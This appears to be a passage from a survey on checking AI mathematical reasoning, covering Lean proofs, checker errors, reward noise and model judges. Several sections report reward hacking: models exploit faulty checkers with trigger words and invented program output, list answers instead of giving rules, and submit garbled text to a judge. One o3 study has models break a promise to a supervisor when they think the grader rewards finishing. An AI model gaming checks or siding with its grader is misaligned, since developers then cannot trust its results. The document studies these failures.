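Nobody therefore needs to reread the inferences of a proof that passes. But Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and add their own axioms, so the developer has to rule out both. The kernel could also contain a bug. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions that Lean has had one that affected its soundness. Running a second, independently written checker reduces this risk. The remaining question is whether the theorem is the one that people wanted to prove.

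### Preference pairs from proof search

Lean can also produce preference data. A model searching for a proof tries several tactics at each point, which creates a tree of attempts. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *OptProver*, sort the tactics in this tree into three ranks:

- **Proved (2):** the tactic is part of a complete proof.
- **Stagnant (1):** Lean accepts the tactic, but the search runs out of time or computing power before it finds a proof from there.
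- **Invalid (0):** Lean returns an error.

Their example of a stagnant step comes from an inequality about positive numbers $u_i$ and $v_i$:

$$\sum_i \left(u_i \log\frac{u_i}{v_i} - u_i + v_i\right) \geq 0$$

Lean allows a tempting step that makes this true inequality impossible to prove. The step splits off the sum of the $v_i$, which is obviously positive, so that the two parts can be proved separately, but the other part may be negative. If there is a single term with $u = v = 1$, the original expression is 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, while the part without $v$ is −1.

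To build the pairs, Li and colleagues label the tactic that led to the proof as "chosen" at each point on a completed proof, and label tactics from the other branches at that point as "rejected", including both invalid and stagnant ones. A rejected tactic isn't necessarily a mistake, since a longer search from it might have found a proof. The label records which tactic led to a proof within the time available, and no annotator has to judge which one looks more promising.

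The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 400 undergraduate problems in optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best value of a quantity. They first trained it on proofs it had found itself, then on preference pairs.

| Training so far | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.25% | 32.00% |
| Its own successful proofs | 28.75% | 50.00% |
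| The same, then ordinary DPO | 31.00% | 52.00% |
| The same, then DPO that also penalises stagnant steps | 36.25% | 53.50% |
| The same, with less weight on unlikely tokens | 37.75% | 55.25% |

Most of the improvement came from the model's own proofs. With 32 attempts, the best preference training added 5.25 points, or 21 problems. The gain was larger with a single attempt, as one would expect if the training mainly taught the model to avoid dead ends.

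*CuDIP* (Shi, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) also uses Lean because high-quality human preference labels are hard to obtain. It gives each tactic a score instead of a rank. After applying the tactic, the model searches for a proof ten times, and the score is the share of searches that succeed. Two tactics form a pair if their scores differ by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, tactics scoring 0.9 and 0.8 would each be paired with one scoring 0.1, but not with each other.

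This resembles the sampling method in *Math-Shepherd*, except that Lean rejects an invalid step immediately, so the step can't score well just because a later step corrects it. A sound step can still get a low score if the rest of the proof is hard.

Running ten searches for every tactic takes a long time, so Shi and colleagues ran them for only 2,000 proof states at each level of difficulty. They then trained a language model to predict the scores for the rest, so many of the labels are estimates. After four rounds of training, their best model solved 38.5% of the MiniF2F test problems, which come mainly from school competitions, compared with 34.4% before. That is ten more problems out of 244. The detailed scores may not have contributed much, because in a separate comparison the model trained on them solved only one more test problem than the model trained on simpler pairs.

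### Does the formal statement mean what people intended?

A formal statement can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose someone enters the earlier fraction problem into Lean as x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and declares x to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). When Lean divides natural numbers, it drops the remainder, so 2/5 is 0. The correct answer, 14, satisfies the equation because 14/35 is also 0, but so does 7, because 7/14 is 0. Every natural number except 3 satisfies it, since Lean also gives 0 when a subtraction would be negative or a number is divided by zero.

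Lean would therefore accept a proof that 7 is a solution, and every inference in it would be valid. Declaring x to be a rational number, which can be a fraction, leaves 14 as the only solution.

Some mistakes in a formal statement are less dangerous because they make it impossible to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) gives a Lean version in which n is at least 3 and a, b and c are each greater than 0. Without the condition on n, 3² + 4² = 5² would be a counterexample, as would 0³ + 1³ = 1³ without the condition on a. Nobody could then prove the statement, and the failure might alert someone to the mistake. An unwanted extra condition is worse because it can make the statement trivial to prove. For example, a statement that accidentally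 required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3 would cover no cases.

Jiang and colleagues point out that no automatic method can confirm that a translation captures everything in the original. They manually checked GPT-4's translations of logic problems into Lean. Depending on the prompt, 94% to 99% were correct for problems in simple language, but only 60% to 75% for problems in more natural language.

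Research papers are harder still. In *FormalTCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took one central result from each of 143 recent papers in theoretical computer science. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted much of the formal material, and five experts with several publications in the field checked and corrected it. On a sample that more than one expert checked, the experts agreed on 86% of the core claims (short summaries of each paper's main result), 90% of the full statements in English and 93% of the formal proofs.

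These are raw percentages, so they don't show how much agreement would occur by chance. For the formal proofs, the experts had to judge whether each proof was faithful to the argument in the paper, which Lean can't check. Their disagreements can't have been about whether the inferences were valid, because Lean had already accepted the proofs.

The experts substantially changed 31% of the model's formal statements but only 15% of its formal proofs. A formal proof is usually far longer than its statement, but Lean's error messages help a model correct the proof. Lean gives no error when a statement is well formed but means the wrong thing.

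Wang and colleagues also tested models without expert help. The best, Claude Opus 5, translated 11.2% of the English statements correctly. Given the experts' formal statements, it proved 28.7% of them within eight attempts. The 11.2% figure may be too low, because a translation counted as correct only if a program could prove it logically equivalent to the experts' version, and the program may have missed some of those proofs.

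Mistranslating a problem into Lean often does little harm when the goal is to train a model to write Lean proofs. Li and colleagues had nearly 7,000 problems translated into Lean for their training data, and a valid proof of a slightly wrong statement is still a valid example of proving. But if a developer wants to check a solution written in English, a proof of a different statement doesn't show whether that solution is correct.

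Even when a theorem is translated perfectly, Lean can verify it without verifying the English proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish between finding some Lean proof of a theorem and translating a particular written proof step by step. An AI system can replace a faulty step with a sound one while it translates, and Lean will accept the result. They argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it. This mismatch doesn't make the Lean proof invalid, but a developer who used the Lean result to reward the written proof could be rewarding reasoning that nobody had checked.

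### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Putting a major proof into Lean used to take years, because Lean needs every step that a human author would skip. Mathematicians began a multi-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents completed a formal proof in 11 days in August 2026. The proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

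The agents wrote about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost $150,000, or about $5 per theorem, not counting the text the agents read. Individuals can afford smaller projects. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days.

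Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. A program confirmed that this statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library, and two external checkers tested the proof. To trust the result, a mathematician needs to understand only that line and its definitions, not the 13 million lines of proof.

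The agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves, and some were false. About an hour and a half before the proof was finished, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. According to the lemma, two maps into a geometric object whose points can be added together are equal if r times the first equals r times the second. This holds for maps that respect addition, but the formal version lacked that condition. Without it, the lemma fails when the second map is the first one shifted by a nonzero point that gives zero when multiplied by r.

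A false lemma like this could waste a lot of work, but it couldn't have made the final theorem wrong, because Lean would never have accepted a proof of the lemma. People who want to reuse the intermediate results don't have the same protection. Asher used AI agents to compare some of these results with the papers they came from, and found that some covered only the special cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone who cites one of these as a formal proof of the general theorem would be mistaken. The comparison found no mathematical errors in the papers or in the Lean proof.

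### Errors in published proofs

A larger project did find errors. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that formalised the classification in 24 days, in about 43.1 million lines. A few days later, the company released a formal version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry.

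Most of the errors that the classification project exposed were minor. The most notable was in a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, calls it a key theorem in the classification and explains that it is true but the published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

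Unlike many human readers, Lean rejects an invalid step even when its conclusion is true, so the agents had to replace the faulty step with a valid argument before they could continue.

The statement of the classification also takes more work to check than Fermat's, because it depends on definitions of several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. A mistake in any of these definitions could change what the theorem means.

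In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena notes that OpenAI has since retracted three because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the code made a difference. If each paper was equally likely to be retracted, there was about a 17% chance that all three would lack code, and a higher chance if the same mistake affected all three. For many of the papers with code, nobody has yet systematically run the tests that Xena recommends for AI-written Lean code.

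## Where do automatic checks go wrong?

An automatic check can misjudge an answer, or accept a right answer that rests on bad reasoning. Models can also learn to pass a check without doing the intended task. Some models improve on tests even when the reward is random, so a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the check caused it. Developers have fixes for most of these problems, but the measured gains from these fixes are often small.

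### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In one GSM8K problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The question is how many masks he uses every two days. Uesato and colleagues trained a model on final answers, and it correctly calculated that he uses six a day. But it then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and gave the right answer, 12. An answer matcher would give this solution full reward.

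Uesato and colleagues measured how often this happens with different training methods. In each round of reinforcement learning, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to the training problems, then learned to imitate the ones the researchers selected, either by their final answers or by a reward model's scores. Some versions of the model had first learned to imitate human-written solutions. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers picked one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

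| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions only | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Final answers only | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward model trained on outcome labels | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
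| Human solutions, then reward model trained on step labels | Reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human solutions, then reward model trained on outcome labels | Reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first two versions got almost the same share of final answers wrong, but the one trained only on final answers reached its right answers through flawed reasoning much more often. The exact rates are uncertain because annotators often disagreed about these solutions, and the range for the first row is 7.9% to 31.7%.

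Replacing the final-answer check with a reward model during training cut the rate of flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. For the model trained first on human solutions and then on final answers, using a reward model only to choose among finished solutions cut the rate from 12.1% to 3.7%.

Outcome labels worked about as well here as step labels, the more obvious fix. The reward model trained on outcome labels agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising sound steps was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps may lead to good results more often.

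Newer models still reach some right answers through bad reasoning. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, gave 150 problems to 14 models and got 996 right answers. Of these, 66 (6.6%) came with reasoning that scored 3 or less out of 10.

That score is a rough measure. A model judge, Gemini 3 Pro, decided which steps were valid by comparing them with a short list of necessary statements. The researchers multiplied the share of valid steps by 10, then subtracted up to 3 points for unusual length and up to 5 for an early error. A solution whose steps all passed couldn't score below 7, so the judge must have rejected at least one step in each of the 66. But if the judge rejected only the first step of a ten-step solution of very unusual length, the score could still fall to 9 − 3 − 5 = 1. The judge's scores also had a correlation of only 0.64 with human scores,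 so some of the 66 solutions may have been sound.

### Checks that misjudge the answer

Checkers that compare answers by fixed rules rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one. For example, a checker may reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on a reasoning model's answers to mathematical problems. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on a harder dataset.

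Many rejections have nothing to do with mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers they were designed to handle. For one common configuration, 93% of the failures involved spaces, line breaks or punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Models write these variants less often than Xin's program did, so the figures don't give the error rate in training.

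One of the four checkers also accepted wrong answers. It treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%, so it passed every off-by-one answer it judged when the reference answer was 10,000 or more. For example, it would accept 10,001 when the reference answer was 10,000, but reject 10,000 when the reference answer was 9,999. This could matter in counting problems, where answers are often large and off-by-one errors are common.

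A model judge can recognise equivalent answers that no rule covers, but it may also accept more wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one comparison on problems from MATH, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. By contrast, a reward model in another study accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

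The reference answer can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 16.4% of the model answers marked wrong were actually right. Either the reference answer was incomplete or the checker had failed to match two equivalent answers. They also cite an estimate that about 20% of the human labels in PRM800K are wrong, so using people instead of a program doesn't remove the problem. Proof assistants have a similar weakness when the problem is mistranslated into a formal statement.

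One fix that limits the extra computation is to have a model recheck only the answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues tried this while training a 7-billion-parameter model. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone, and training took 25.7% longer. *TinyV* (2025) describes a similar method that, according to Gupta and Joshi, raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added only 6% to the time per training step.

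*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training with the two types of checker and found that a strong model-based one helped most when the answers were hard to verify. Even a strong checker can't correct a faulty reference answer, however, so somebody has to find and replace it.

### What random errors do to training

Suppose a check accepts a wrong solution with probability $f_p$, the false-positive rate, and rejects a right one with probability $f_n$, the false-negative rate. Suppose also that these errors don't depend on anything else about the solution. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, a right solution earns $1 - f_n$ on average and a wrong one earns $f_p$. The difference is

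$$J = (1 - f_n) - f_p = 1 - f_p - f_n$$

A check's accuracy can be summarized by $J$, the share of right solutions it accepts minus the share of wrong solutions it accepts. A perfect check has a $J$ of 1, while one with 5% false positives and 10% false negatives has a $J$ of 0.85. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sign of $J$ determines the direction of training in a simplified mathematical model of GRPO. If $J$ is positive, right solutions become more common. If it is zero, the reward carries no information, and if it is negative, wrong solutions come to dominate.

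A check with a high $J$ can still reward mostly wrong solutions when a problem is hard. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and the check has the error rates above. On average, 1,000 attempts would look like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong solutions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 accepted solutions, or about 27%, are correct. Over many attempts, training can still push the model toward correct solutions, because a correct solution has a 90% chance of earning the reward and a wrong one has only a 5% chance.

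Progress will be slower, though, and by more than the fall from 1 to 0.85 suggests. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$, so the average gap in advantage between right and wrong solutions is

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the share of solutions that pass. With a perfect check, $q$ is 0.02, $\sigma$ is 0.14 and the gap is about 7.1. With the imperfect check, $q$ is 0.067, $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the gap is about 3.4, less than half as large.

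With eight attempts per group, about 43% of groups would contain at least one accepted solution, but only about 14% would contain a correct one. So in roughly two-thirds of the groups that produced any training signal, the model would be learning only from wrong solutions.

Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that noise delays learning without lowering the final accuracy, as long as $J$ is positive, but developers can train for only a limited time. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad's programming experiments with a $J$ of 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for a clean reward.

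Some models tolerate a lot of noise. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives a $J$ of 0.2. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH problems, compared with 75.9% without noise. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.4. The formula alone therefore isn't enough to predict how a model will respond to noise.

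Developers who know a check's error rates can adjust the training updates to compensate. One method estimates the false-negative rate by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small model. With real checkers, the method gained 1.2 to 2.8 points. It failed when the reference answers were wrong in the same way as the model's own answers, even when the researchers gave it the true error rates. Those errors aren't random, and only rechecking the reference answers helped.

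### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In the example above, the 49 wrong solutions that passed share no pattern. If they all contained the same phrase, training would make that phrase more common, and the false-positive rate would rise.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied checker errors using sums of decimal numbers. The researchers changed a correct checker so that it accepted any solution containing a particular word. With the correct checker, accuracy reached 85.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi. It stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

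The two words had different effects because they go with different behaviour. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still solve the problem correctly. Once nearly every solution contains the word, nearly all attempts get the same reward and learning stops. Rewarding "python" taught the model to write something that looked like a program and then make up its output, which led to wrong answers.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training worked. In one test by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one, and the model's accuracy stalled. They then made the checker accept near misses on one side only. This lowered the initial error rate but gave worse results, perhaps because the model learned to aim consistently too high or too low.

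False negatives did less damage, even when they were very common. A checker that rejected every answer in English gave almost no rewards at first, but one model learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved.

To fix the problem, the researchers replaced the faulty checker with the correct one for some of the training steps. Using the correct checker in one step out of ten was usually enough to keep accuracy from stalling, but preventing collapse required using it in every second step. In most cases, the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The fix also requires a correct checker, which a developer may not have or be able to afford.

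Researchers have seen the same problem with a logic checker that nobody had sabotaged. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), models read descriptions of several trains and had to find a rule that explained which ones went east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." The checker tested only whether the model's answer gave the right direction for every train in the puzzle.

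Models from the GPT-5 and Olmo 3 families sometimes just listed the trains that went east. The list passed the check, but it didn't explain why those trains went east and would be useless for a new train. Models that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without RLVR never did this. The shortcut was more common on hard puzzles, with 458 cases in the ten harder levels and 40 in the ten easier ones. GPT-5 mini used it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high.

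The fix was to rename the trains and test the same answer again. This second test still accepts a rule about red cars but rejects a list of the old names. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model, one with the original checker and one with the renaming checker. With the original checker, a gap developed between the rewards the model earned and those it would have earned after renaming, while the gap stayed near zero with the renaming checker. This comparison covers only one kind of puzzle, but it is stronger evidence than the differences between commercial models, which vary in much more than their use of RLVR.

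Model judges can have similar weaknesses. Huang and colleagues trained a small judge to grade mathematical answers more accurately, then used it to supply rewards. After about 450 training iterations, the model being trained had learned to submit meaningless text that the judge accepted, and its rewards rose sharply while its real accuracy fell.

That judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Such judges can be good at finding errors, but Huang and colleagues think the written reasoning gives a model more opportunity to mislead the judge. When they used a judge that gave only a verdict, its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment, and accuracy didn't collapse.

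When an automatic check accepts a wrong answer, that answer earns the same reward as a right one, so developers can't count on noticing the error from the rewards alone. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect such errors. They propose auditing some answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, which included one language model, this reduced the number of accepted errors and increased the number of correct answers.

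### Models that side with their grader

A model may learn not only to exploit one faulty check but, more generally, to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever its developers want. This is hard to detect, because such a model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained the other on documents saying the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task they could finish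 only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. When it believed that the grader valued honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one, so it was not simply less honest. The models' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, although the strength of the trend varied. The released o3 may behave differently, because these versions had no safety training.

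Learning to exploit a check may make a model more likely to change its behaviour according to what it believes about the grader. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had been trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

Højmark and colleagues don't report a tested fix. They doubt that more varied training would be enough, because a model that predicts its grader well can get as much reward as one that does what its developers intend.

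### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were right. The model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems still rose sharply.

| Reward given for | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (assigned at random) | 21.4 points |
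| Using the required answer format | 13.8 points |

Random rewards contain no information about which solutions are right. Shao and colleagues think these rewards worked because of the clipping in GRPO, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can't fall below 0.72, but clipping doesn't restrict its rise, because the upper limit is 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping restricts it in both directions. Random rewards should therefore make likely tokens even more likely. In this model, one habit that grew stronger was reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to go with right answers.

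Other researchers think the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH problem and checked whether they could complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On new problems that the models couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by tracing memorised answers to particular layers of the network. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had learned to solve the question would show the same change, so this evidence is weaker than that from the completion test.

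Memorisation may not fully explain the gains from random rewards either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping effect is too small to be a useful training signal, and that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's output is. It also reports gains for models outside the Qwen family. In Shao's experiments, however, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

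Some of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting point. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared several papers' results with the scores the same models could get without reinforcement learning. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, since adding examples takes almost no effort.

A developer can guard against these mistakes by training a second copy of the model with random rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards added 29.1 points and random ones added 21.4, so only about 8 points depended on the rewards being correct. It also helps to test on problems published after the model's training data was collected and to use models from several families.

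Few studies take the last precaution far enough. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. These include Huang's study, which found that a second opinion on rejected answers adds 2.3 points. Memorised problems are less of a concern in that study because both models it compared started from the same Qwen model and would have had the same advantage.

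## Who judges a proof that no program can check?

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, and a proof ends with the statement it set out to prove, so a program can't grade it by matching a final answer. AI agents can now put long arguments into Lean, but a valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written one is sound. Developers therefore usually have experts label a small set of proofs, train a model judge on those labels, and have people audit some of its work. The best judges tested by the middle of 2026 gave the right verdict about 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the proofs, and most judges accepted bad proofs more often than they rejected good ones.

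### 20,000 labels from under 100 hours of checking

Yang and colleagues used this kind of compromise to train their judges, the ProofVerifier models. They divided their proofs into batches, each with one source of problems, one model as the author and one way of writing. In some batches, the model wrote a proof from scratch. In others, it reworded an official solution or filled in key steps that the researchers had removed from one. Each batch went through the same procedure:

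1. The researchers generated proofs for 5% of the batch's problems as a pilot.
2. Three models gave five verdicts on each proof. DeepSeek-R1 judged it three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash once each. The researchers kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed.
3. People checked samples in three rounds, which brought the total checked to about 0.5%, 1% and then 2.5% of the batch. They had to agree with the models on 75% of the proofs in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third.
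4. If the batch failed any round, the researchers discarded all of it. If it passed, they generated the rest and used the models' unanimous verdicts as labels.

Eighteen of the 30 batches passed, and people agreed with the models on an average of 94.3% of the proofs in those batches. Checking took less than 100 hours. The researchers estimate that labelling the whole training set by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours.

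That estimate is rough because only about 15,000 of the 20,904 examples came from the audited batches. Most of the others were official solutions, students' work or deliberately worthless proofs, which hardly needed judging. Labelling those 15,000 by hand would have taken 750 to 1,500 hours at 50 to 100 hours per thousand proofs, the range the researchers considered. The saving is still roughly eight- to fifteenfold.

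The human checks mattered more than the unanimous voting might suggest. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were each right about 75% of the time on the researchers' own test set. If five verdicts of that quality were independent, a unanimous verdict would be right with probability

$$\frac{0.75^5}{0.75^5 + 0.25^5} \approx 0.996$$

But averaged over all 30 batches, people agreed with the models' unanimous verdicts only about 85% of the time, and in the worst batch only half the time. The models evidently make many of the same mistakes, so more votes from them wouldn't have replaced the audit.

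The 94.3% is probably a little too high. Each batch's result is based on 15 to 28 proofs, and a batch with a true agreement rate of 85% would reach 90% on a sample of 22 about a third of the time. Yang and colleagues calculate that they can be 90% confident that a batch that only just passed has a true rate above 79.1%.

The audit also removed many of the hardest cases. It rejected seven of the 11 batches in which a model had filled in missing steps, but only five of the other 19. Filled-in proofs tend to have the subtlest errors, because most of the text comes from a correct solution. One such proof is about a game in which two players take turns writing S or O on a row of 2,000 squares, and the first to complete SOS wins. The model's text included an explanation of why a player who moves into the gap between two suitably spaced S's will lose, but no proof that the second player can always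 create such a trap. A judge needs practice on errors like this, but reliable labels for them are the hardest to get.

The largest ProofVerifier model, with 32 billion parameters, judged 82.4% of the test proofs correctly, up from 72.5% before training. It did better than GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the models that supplied its labels. On proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, the collection marked by former olympiad competitors, it scored 81.3%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Flash's 82.7%.

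Yang and colleagues also compared their smallest judge with one of the same size that other researchers had trained on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs from that corpus.

| Training labels | Yang and colleagues' test | Open Proof Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Model verdicts with human audits | 76.8% | 75.7% |
| Human verdicts | 64.6% | 82.0% |

Each judge did better on proofs like those it was trained on, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of label is better. The smallest ProofVerifier model rejected only about 57% of the invalid proofs in its own test set.

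### Checking the judge's criticisms

A judge that chooses between "correct" and "incorrect" will be right half the time by guessing. If its reward depends only on the verdict, training will reinforce whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess. Yang and colleagues saw this in their judges, which sometimes wrote repetitive, garbled analyses that ended in the right verdict. Performance often collapsed within five to ten training steps of such text appearing. They added another model that cancelled the reward when the writing was garbled, but that model didn't check the mathematics.

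Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a way to check whether the criticisms are true. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of them. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The researchers then trained a judge to write an analysis of a proof and predict its score.

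At first, the judge's reward depended on giving the right score and following a set format. It could earn full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and citing a flaw the proof didn't have. For example, the polished solution to the earlier fraction problem defines x but expands a bracket wrongly. A judge that rejected it for never defining x would give the right verdict for a false reason.

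The experts therefore also scored the judge's analyses, and the researchers used these scores to train a second judge, which they call a meta-verifier. If the judge predicts a score of $s'$ for a proof that deserves $s$, its reward becomes

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the analysis follows the format and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's score for it. An invented criticism with an $R_{\text{meta}}$ of 0 now earns nothing, even if the verdict is right. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and this measurement, however, so some of the gain could come from the judge learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

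The researchers then used the judge to train a model that writes proofs. The model also had to assess its own proof, and its reward was

$$R = 0.76 \times \text{proof score} + 0.24 \times \text{quality of the self-assessment}$$

A model that writes a worthless proof can receive a reward of 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless, but receives nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. The researchers designed the reward this way because a model that wrote and assessed a proof in the same response tended to rate it as correct even when the separate judge could easily find flaws.

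As the proofs improved, people took longer to label them, and the researchers gradually automated that work too. The judge analysed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no problems, the proof got 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

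Experts did grade the finished system's best proofs, and judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam Competition, where the best human score was 90. For each problem that the system fully solved, the proof it chose had passed all 64 of the system's own checks. These results are good evidence that the judge was useful in training, but the proofs were selected with a great deal of computation, and a single verdict from the judge would be less reliable.

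### How good are model judges?

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges on the 1,860 labelled steps in Hard2Verify. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct steps a judge accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects, so a judge that accepts every step scores 50%.

GPT-5 did best, with 86.5% on single steps and 89.7% on whole solutions, but it scored only 70.6% at naming the first wrong step. Asking it to label every step and then taking the first one it rejected raised this to 76.7%, perhaps because it then checked each step more closely.

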